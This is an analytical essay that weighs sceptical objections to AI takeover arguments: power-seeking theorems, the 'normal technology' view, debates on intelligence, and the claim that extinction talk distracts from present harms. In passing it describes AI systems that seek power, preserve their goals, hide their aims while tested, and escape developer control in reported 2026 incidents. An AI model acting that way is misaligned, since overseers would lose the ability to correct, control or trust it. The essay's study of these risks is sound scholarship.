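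If that prediction is right, teaching AI systems about Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. If it is wrong, that is probably because a sensible agent would see all the dream states as much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this second answer, but it undermines the original proof, which also got its result by counting states as though each were a separate chance of a high reward.

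The fix wouldn't be easy in practice, because Dreamland would have to run on a real computer that someone could unplug. An agent that valued counting sheep would have a reason to prevent that. But Thorstad's point about counting still holds. The number of states depends on how finely we divide up the world, so a defender of the theorem has to explain which differences between states an AI system would care about.

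His third challenge is that counting possible rewards is weak evidence of how a trained agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list multiplies the permutations that favour crime but doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He didn't acquire his values by shuffling numbers, and developers don't train AI systems that way either.

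I think this is the strongest of the three challenges, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it. They say we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking only if we have no other information, and we do know that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They add that it may still be hard to find rewards without bad incentives. So we can't use the theorem to estimate how likely a trained system is to seek power unless we also know how training shapes its aims.

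### Random desires and small biases

Gallow sets aside these doubts about trained systems and asks what would follow if an AI system's desires really were random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives each way the world might turn out a random number for how well it would satisfy her. The draw doesn't favour any outcome in advance, and we can't infer how much Sia values one outcome from how much she values another.

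He proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer one act to another as the other way round. He does find three biases, however:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results. An unpredictable act mixes outcomes she likes with outcomes she dislikes, so its expected value tends to be middling, and a middling act is less often the best one available. In his illustration with three acts, the chances of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.
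- In many decisions she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them, since her present desires are a better guide to what she presently wants.
- She tends to choose acts that leave her more choices later.

To illustrate the last bias, Gallow imagines a game in which Sia is offered a different prize each day until she takes one. With ten prizes of random value, the first is the best only one time in ten, so she will usually wait. The reasoning is the same as in the shutdown example.

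Gallow argues that a bias towards more choices is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if she survives. Other things being equal, she is much more likely to play, because playing leads to more choices. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to pick either.

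Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false", and that it gives at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even desire preservation, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

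One problem with using Gallow's result against the wider argument is that it compares individual acts or complete plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about steps that many plans share. Suppose that 90 of Sia's 100 possible plans begin with acquiring money. If each plan is equally likely to be the best, there is a 90% chance that she starts by acquiring money, even if she is equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair. In reply to a critic, Gallow acknowledged that having more plans of a given kind makes her more likely to choose one of them. He added that such plans may also leave more to chance, which would make her less likely to choose them, and said he had no idea which effect would be larger in the critic's example.

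The other problem is that how much Sia values one outcome should be evidence of how much she values similar ones. An agent that loves a world with a billion paperclips would probably also love a world with a billion and one. Gallow agrees that his probability distribution over desires is the right thing to challenge, and asks his critics which one they would use instead. That is a fair question, but it's equally hard for anyone predicting what an agent will do without knowing its goals.

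### When power does become predictable

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney partly defends the thesis. He responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, and agrees with them that the existing theorems assume too much about agents and their surroundings. He considers agents that maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose whatever gives the best result on average by their own standards. He assumes nothing about their final goals except that the agents prefer some outcomes to others.

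For Tarsney, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for different outcomes. "Wider" can mean different things, and he proves different results for each:

| How the more powerful position compares | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| It keeps every possibility the other offers and adds more | More likely than not to choose it |
| It extends the other's possibilities in every direction | Almost certain to choose it |
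| It contains a relabelled copy of the other's possibilities | At least as likely to choose it as the other |
| It contains such a copy with room to spare in every direction | More likely than not to choose it |

Survival, for example, keeps every possibility and adds more, since an agent that survives can still do nothing, which is all it could do if destroyed. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power extend an agent's possibilities in almost every direction. An agent would also accept some risk, if it were small enough, to get such an improvement. But Tarsney admits that real choices rarely fit these descriptions, because nearly every action closes off some possibilities that another would leave open.

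He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power will predict what such agents do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the other nine at about 8.3% each. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest will choose the first option. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose the second, because the first would give it only about an 11% chance. Neither option gives more power in general, so we can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

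This problem mostly goes away when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, no position is better, and Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most such agents would be tempted by it unless they already expected to do very well without it or seeking it had very serious downsides. If future AI systems operate in a world like ours, where even the most powerful can't hope for anything close to absolute power and trying for it is risky, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

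So instrumental convergence better supports the case made by Yudkowsky and Soares, who imagine a superintelligence able to defeat everyone, than worries about many limited systems that compete with one another. It also follows that keeping any one system far from being able to defeat everyone would reduce its incentive to seek power as well as its ability to get it.

Tarsney leaves important parts of the argument unproved. Power isn't always something that one agent gains at another's expense. Suppose some friends all want the same pizza toppings, but each would go along with anyone who asked for something different. Each of them then has complete power over the order. He thinks one agent's power comes at least partly at another's expense when they want different things and won't give way. He also sets aside the possibility that an agent might simply be averse to seeking power. Most importantly,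 he doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals or that they will be hard to align. He says he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

### How far the sceptical case goes

Training doesn't pick aims at random, so results about random aims, including these proofs and Gallow's finding of only small biases, can't establish whether trained agents are safe. Training could make power-seeking less common than it would be among agents with random aims, for example by penalising it. It could also make power-seeking more common, since a system trained on long and difficult tasks may earn more reward when it obtains extra money, access or computing time. Gallow says that we need careful empirical work on which goals AI systems are likely to have.

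Thorstad also asks for proof that a "wide range" of intelligent agents would pursue catastrophic power, which is more than the argument requires. Carlsmith's premise requires only that some of the systems people release would do so. Banks have vaults because a few people would rob them, even though most wouldn't. Thorstad's own restraint comes from his concern for others and for fairness, and the dispute is over whether AI systems will have any such concern.

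Thorstad's reasons for expecting they will are weaker than his criticism of the theorem. He discusses a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so it can test treatments. Thorstad thinks a system able to understand human instructions and morality is unlikely to take the instruction so literally. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI chatbot, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with this one aim. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect people to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds.

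This is reasonable evidence against the crudest version of the worry, in which a machine doesn't understand what people mean, but weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do with real power. A chatbot can give the right answer to a moral question without that answer guiding its actions over a long task. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have good reason not to tell us. We should therefore expect a polite refusal both from a system that cares about people and from a capable one that is hiding its aims. GPT-4o was probably not hiding anything, but we can't infer from its answer whether a later system would be.

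Thorstad also asked GPT-4o about the game in which an agent learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. GPT-4o rejected that strategy as inefficient, because the game gives points for chests. But GPT-4o had access to the rule when it answered, and being able to explain a rule doesn't protect a system from goal misgeneralisation when its training leaves the goal unclear.

Thorstad is right that governments should want a strong argument before they act on a fear of extinction, and the power-seeking theorems don't provide one. If Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty depends on the idea that almost any goal leads a system to seek power, the sceptics have given good reasons to lower it. They haven't shown how far to lower it, because that depends on which aims training produces and how strongly a system would hold them when it had a real chance to take control.

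## The objection that AI is a normal technology people can control

An AI system that seeks power still needs an opportunity to take it, and people decide how much access it gets. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, build on this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean minor, and accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think doing so will require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

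They offer this as the median outcome and put no probability on it, so they may disagree with Carlsmith less than it appears. Someone could think AI will most likely turn out like electricity and still give the catastrophe he describes a 5% chance. The two sides disagree mainly about whether ordinary safeguards would make that chance negligible.

### Why the effects of AI may arrive slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three processes that people often group together as "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person or firm to use the products, and it may require new habits, new ways of organising work and new laws. They argue that each process has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so even a sudden leap in methods would take decades to transform the economy.

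Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification barely showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Generative AI seems to have spread faster, since 40% of American adults used it in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

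Adoption is slower still where mistakes can cause serious harm. The American company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the sepsis. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of development because developers could not let them learn by crashing, whereas AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself.

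For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor distrust exam-style tests of AI. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests remembering and applying legal knowledge. It doesn't measure how well someone prepares a legal filing, where there is no single right answer.

Slow adoption matters for misalignment because it gives people time to find faults. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of something important. They think organisations adopt all technology in this way, and that a system that followed instructions literally enough to turn the world into paperclips would fail many earlier tests.

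This deals with systems that misread their instructions, but not with Carlsmith's worry about systems that behave well only while people are testing them.

### Limiting what a capable system can do

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Humans have changed little biologically since prehistoric times, but technology has made them vastly more powerful, and Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a continuation of this. Better AI also makes its users more capable, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. They allow for exceptions such as chess, where a human partner can do little better than accept the machine's move. But they think few real tasks are like this, and that people can handle those few with narrow tools, as they do for the fastest parts of controlling a nuclear reactor.

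Narayanan and Kapoor break the feared catastrophe into two steps, in which greater capability gives AI systems more power and more power leads to a loss of control. People who expect superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to make powerful systems safe by aligning them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from becoming powerful.

Narayanan and Kapoor's methods for controlling AI mostly come from existing engineering. "Least privilege" gives a system only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and designers can make its actions reversible. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because the reviewer would end up approving actions without checking them, or the firm would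 lose business to a less careful rival. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying, monitoring and correcting what AI does.

In their account of gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues described the same pressure from less careful rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic because they think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. In self-driving cars, for example, Waymo was known for caution and became the safety leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently. Its harms are hard to trace to a particular product, regulators acted slowly, and competition from TikTok pushed other companies towards similar feeds.

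Hidden misalignment would probably be harder to notice than a car crash, and in that way more like the harms of social media. The system in Carlsmith's argument works well and makes money until it has a chance to take power, so customers would have no reason to avoid it before then. Regulators would have to look for a danger that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss systems that behave well only until they have enough power. They call this an important engineering problem and say that developers already test for it. Defenders can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to catch this behaviour. If defenders miss something, secure infrastructure would limit the damage. This plan is reasonable, but engineering problems can be as hard as fusion power, so the label doesn't show how hard this one is.

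Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that they think the risk may turn out to be zero and that research could show this. The asteroid YR4 posed a similar kind of risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but it was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. A speculative risk in this sense may still deserve attention, as YR4 did. But the astronomers knew which measurements would settle the question, and nobody has an equally decisive measurement for the aims of a future AI system.

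### Resilience instead of restriction

Governments must act before they know which side is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they can't simply compromise between the two views. Restricting powerful AI to a few closely watched companies might help contain a superintelligence. It would also concentrate power and leave many products exposed to the same flaws. Releasing models openly would spread power and help defenders, but it could make a dangerous system impossible to recall.

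They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. Many of their proposals would help whichever view is right, including early warning systems, whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. Other measures, such as encouraging open models, would help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously for now and be ready to change course.

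This advice is more useful than a recommendation based on one forecast, but it suits disasters that people can recover from. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but nobody could undo a permanent loss of control. Resilience helps against that danger only if it stops the early stages. Better cybersecurity would do this by stopping a system from copying itself onto other computers, but it would do less against a system that already had permission to use them.

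### What Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2026

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is a normal technology in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted that AI was changing the labour market slowly but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that month, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that they had never relied on slow adoption to protect people from misuse. An attacker can use a new capability at once, without reorganising a company around it, so safety depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it.

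Narayanan and Kapoor still opposed broad restrictions. Rules against the spread of nuclear weapons are partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimated that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Governments would therefore need increasingly intrusive powers to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation. But Narayanan and Kapoor were willing to accept some milder measures, such as testing before release, if these gave defenders time to prepare.

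The distinction between adoption and attack also weakens their case about misalignment, because an AI agent acting against its developer's wishes wouldn't have to wait for firms to reorganise either. It would need access to computers and enough skill to use them, and it might have both inside the laboratory that built it.

Narayanan stated a further condition in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. He took this possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it. The 2025 essay had also discussed it, but said AI was more likely to take over AI research gradually than at a single moment.

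There is some evidence that AI research still needs people. An August 2026 essay listed on the authors' website, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, is based on two case studies. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, and engineering is a large part of the work. Karen Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the testing organisation METR found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. This isn't yet the discontinuity Narayanan described, but we would expect to see faster improvement on the way to one.

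By September, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their developers' control during tests. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, their most substantial writing on AI safety since the original essay. They presented their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Their main example of misalignment in 2025 had been an imaginary paperclip machine, but they now had to explain incidents that involved real agents and did not depend on customers adopting them.

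### Pinker, Alexander and the meaning of intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts an earlier step, the idea that AI will keep becoming more intelligent until it can overpower everyone. He was already sceptical of such scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In autumn 2026 the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and set out his arguments in an open letter instead.

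He argued that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that increases from animals to dull humans to clever ones, and then to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. It is also limited by what it can learn through observation and experiment, so however clever it is, it can't work out by thought alone what a new drug will do inside a human body.

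Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his own argument needs only common sense. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will presumably be more intelligent still, and that at some point these systems will exceed humans. He agreed that progress will eventually level off, but saw no good reason to expect this to happen just below human ability.

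Alexander also offered evidence that intelligence is partly a single general ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared factor *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. Alexander says successive AI models follow the same pattern, and that the ones that translate best also write the best sonnets and political forecasts, often without special training in these skills.

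Alexander's most effective point was about Pinker's own record. He traced Pinker's doubts about further progress to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 the two took part in a dispute over simple questions that GPT-3 got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds one. Alexander expected larger models to solve such problems, Pinker guessed they wouldn't, and GPT-4 solved them. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

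These failures should make people less willing to trust Pinker's predictions about what AI won't be able to do, but they don't refute his argument. His 2023 remark was about the speed of progress, and someone can underestimate GPT-4 and still be right that no amount of thinking replaces an experiment. The evidence about *g* is also limited. If later models are better at everything partly because companies gave them more data, computing power and training of every kind, their skills would improve together even without a single underlying ability.

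The need for experiments probably protects people more from some dangers than from others. Drugs and economic policies take time to test, and Narayanan and Kapoor also think society will limit experiments on people. But an AI system looking for a flaw in a computer program can easily try thousands of attacks and see immediately whether each one worked. Carlsmith's argument requires superhuman skill at only a few tasks that confer power, such as hacking.

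Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in November in a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write. In one of the scenario's endings, a superintelligent AI waits until it appears to be aligned, cures most diseases, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker stresses that Alexander takes this kind of outcome seriously and has publicly estimated the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Those estimates are high, and Pinker is right to ask for strong arguments behind them. But showing that this story is far-fetched wouldn't tell us much about the total risk, since any story that detailed is unlikely.

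The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that systems trained mainly on text lack a good working model of the physical world. If he is right, investors and forecasters who extrapolate from today's chatbots will be disappointed, and Carlsmith's estimate of when dangerous systems become feasible may be too early. But LeCun objects to only one method of building human-level AI and wants researchers to try others, so his argument doesn't show that AI is safe.

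### How many chances would people have?

Swoboda and colleagues examine two arguments from newspapers and interviews that are close to the normal-technology view. One, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, is that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only if people built it, gave up control over the resources it needs, automated the whole economy, let it use weapons of mass destruction, and failed to shut it down. People could intervene at each of these steps. Pinker makes a short version of the argument in *Enlightenment Now*, where he advises "don't build one" about an all-powerful and malevolent computer.

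Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists are nearly worthless. A system that much better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking wouldn't need their permission to get money or weapons, and would have prepared for the off switch. They have more hope for the decision whether to build it, but people would have to recognise the danger in advance and agree to hold back. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in AI development, and no leading laboratory joined. (Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the institute.)

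Their criticism of the later checkpoints holds only for a system that can defeat every defence. Restricting access and keeping an off switch could make a real difference against the more limited systems in Carlsmith's argument. The 2023 refusal is also weak evidence about what companies would do after a frightening failure, because the letter came well before AI agents broke out of their developers' limits.

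Multiple checkpoints can provide less protection than they appear to if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are five, and each has an 80% chance of stopping a dangerous system. If they work independently, all five fail only about three times in 10,000. But if each depends on people recognising the same hidden danger, and there is a 20% chance that they won't, all five fail 20% of the time. Adding more checkpoints of the same kind wouldn't reduce that risk, but adding independent ones would, such as a spending limit that applies even when everyone trusts the system.

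According to the other argument, the Argument from Human Frailty, AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, greedy, ignorant or badly governed. On this view, we already have good reasons to reduce these failings, so there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues agree that addressing these failings would reduce many serious risks. They reject the conclusion, partly because several groups of researchers could each act sensibly and still produce results that become dangerous when others combine them.

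If failing to foresee the combination is a human failing too, as a defender could reply, then every disaster involving technology comes from human failings, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Finding out which failings matter most requires studying how a takeover might happen, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. People may also be unable to overcome their failings well enough. Swoboda and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun, both leading experts, assess the risk so differently that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong.

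Narayanan and Kapoor expect most harm to come from people and organisations that use AI for their own ends, but they also want more funding for research on risks.

### Two predictions about human limits

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that chance determines much of the outcome in both areas and that humans already perform close to the limit.

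The prediction about persuasion now looks less likely to hold. In a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

This doesn't refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. They had already objected that people often give to charity willingly, so a donation doesn't show that AI can persuade someone to do something dangerous or self-destructive. But they also claimed that humans are near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, which is hard to reconcile with a threefold advantage over professionals. A better test would measure whether AI could persuade trained employees to break a security rule. Even if AI did poorly on that test,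 the result would be only partly reassuring, because a system that could offer people money might not need to persuade them to act against their own interests.

The forecasting prediction is easier to test fairly, because AI systems and people can answer the same questions in a tournament before anyone knows the outcomes. Alexander's point that newer models forecast better than older ones doesn't settle whether the prediction is right, because the comparison has to be with trained people. If an AI system repeatedly beat the best human teams by a clear margin, that would refute the prediction, but a tie would be consistent with it.

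There is a loophole, however, because Narayanan and Kapoor weren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) If AI won by being better calibrated, they could dismiss that as a minor human weakness, so they would need to set the allowance before seeing the results. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, expects both predictions to fail.

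### Faster models, slower firms

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would take. A model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) shows this rising from a few minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and newer models have reached that range.

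Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about exams partly apply here. METR's tasks are mostly about software and have clear measures of success, unlike much professional work. A system that fails half the time may also be useless to a business that can't easily check the results. Still, someone who expected AI to stall would not have predicted a rise from minutes to hours in three years.

Firms have changed much more slowly. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to census figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. There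 is little sign yet of the sudden transformation that some technology leaders expected.

Forecasts about particular jobs have also predicted change too soon. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Prospect, a British magazine, reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists failed forecasts for 2025, including one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of all software code by the end of the year. His forecast may not have been far off for Anthropic itself, which says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged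 into its software in May 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy has held up well, and even some of their critics accept it. The LessWrong essay says they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. The version of the essay on its author's website objects that they move too quickly from "the effects arrive gradually" to "AI is like past technologies". That objection is fair, because a technology can spread slowly through offices and hospitals and still be dangerous in the few places where it is most advanced.

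They may also be predicting more change than the word "normal" suggests. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads Narayanan as expecting a gradual path over several decades to systems that could replace humans in much of what they do. If that reading is right, slow adoption would postpone the problem of controlling very capable systems without solving it. The extra decades would help only if people used them to develop controls that work.

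The claim that control is routine has weakened most. Narayanan and Kapoor expected firms to restrict AI systems until they had proved reliable, but in 2026 some of the world's best-resourced developers failed to contain agents during their own tests. If those failures came from skipping known precautions, such as limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, the normal-technology view still holds, because developers can fix the problem by enforcing the precautions. The view would be much harder to defend if agents kept defeating controls that competent operators had applied properly, or if developers could no longer tell whether the controls were working. Rapid adoption in high-stakes work without proof of reliability would also count against it, and so would a sharp acceleration in AI research with few people involved.

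## The objection that fear of catastrophe distracts from present harms

In June 2023, a month after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how public debate handles risk, cites the editorial as a leading example of a complaint that many critics share. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control the danger, but the *Nature* editors objected to the conversation about it. Whether that conversation does damage is a separate question from whether the danger is real.

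Critics often run four claims together:

- Talk of extinction takes attention and money away from people whom AI already harms.
- It advertises AI, since a product that could end the world must be powerful.
- It helps large companies shape regulation in their own favour, which is known as regulatory capture.
- It rests on a suspect ideology.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and none of them would show that misaligned AI is safe. People can profit from the fear of a real danger, as locksmiths do from the fear of burglary.

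### The Distraction Argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues pieced together what they call the Distraction Argument from the *Nature* editorial, a blog post by Thorstad and remarks by critics such as Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google after a dispute over her research on the dangers of language models. In its best form, the argument is that a company that warns publicly about superintelligence looks responsible, so journalists and regulators may press it less about biased software or invaded privacy. Similarly, a politician who hosts a summit on extinction can put off a harder fight over the AI that police and employers already use.

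Stated formally, the argument has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. It also lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus their bills on AI that doesn't exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI does today.

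Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they credit ChatGPT, whose success would explain both the investment and the worry. This reply is weakened by the fact that OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, was itself founded partly out of fear. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 conversation with the philosopher Émile Torres, Gebru recounts how alarm at Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind led to the founding of OpenAI, and how some of OpenAI's people later left to start Anthropic. So fear probably did increase investment, by leading worried people to start AI companies.

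The replies about executives and companies are better. Executives have long dominated policy discussions in other industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played risks down. AI executives would probably argue for self-regulation whether or not anyone mentioned extinction. AI companies have also talked about present harms. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically false pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. That year, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety. This would be hard to explain if the company wanted people to be afraid.

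In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise as it stands, because attention isn't always a fixed quantity and alarm about one risk can make people look harder at others. They admit there may be some trade-offs, but they call the argument "largely unsupported".

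That verdict is fair to the argument as they state it, but their evidence has a gap. Laws on deepfakes show that politicians kept working on present harms, though a critic could still say they would have done more if nobody had been talking about extinction. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI. His affiliation doesn't make the replies wrong, but it matters because several of them depend on his and his co-authors' judgement of which explanation is more plausible.

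### What extinction headlines do to public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested the claim about public attention. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they couldn't choose convenient ones afterwards.

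Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate dangers or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

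The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the change in those ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
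| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so they corrected for the likelihood that a few differences would look significant by chance. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 is clearly more than chance. The fall of 0.42 just misses the usual cutoff of 0.05, with an adjusted *P* of 0.051. That fall fits the distraction objection, but it didn't recur in the larger third study. People in every group of that study also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

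This is good evidence against the idea that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because each participant read only five items. The experimenters also decided what everyone read, whereas the critics are partly complaining about what editors choose to print. An extinction story could leave readers just as worried about other harms and still replace an article about a faulty benefits system. Hoes worded her conclusion carefully in the University of Zurich announcement of the study, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

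Fear of extinction may not even hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They think warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death.

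### Budgets, bills and summits

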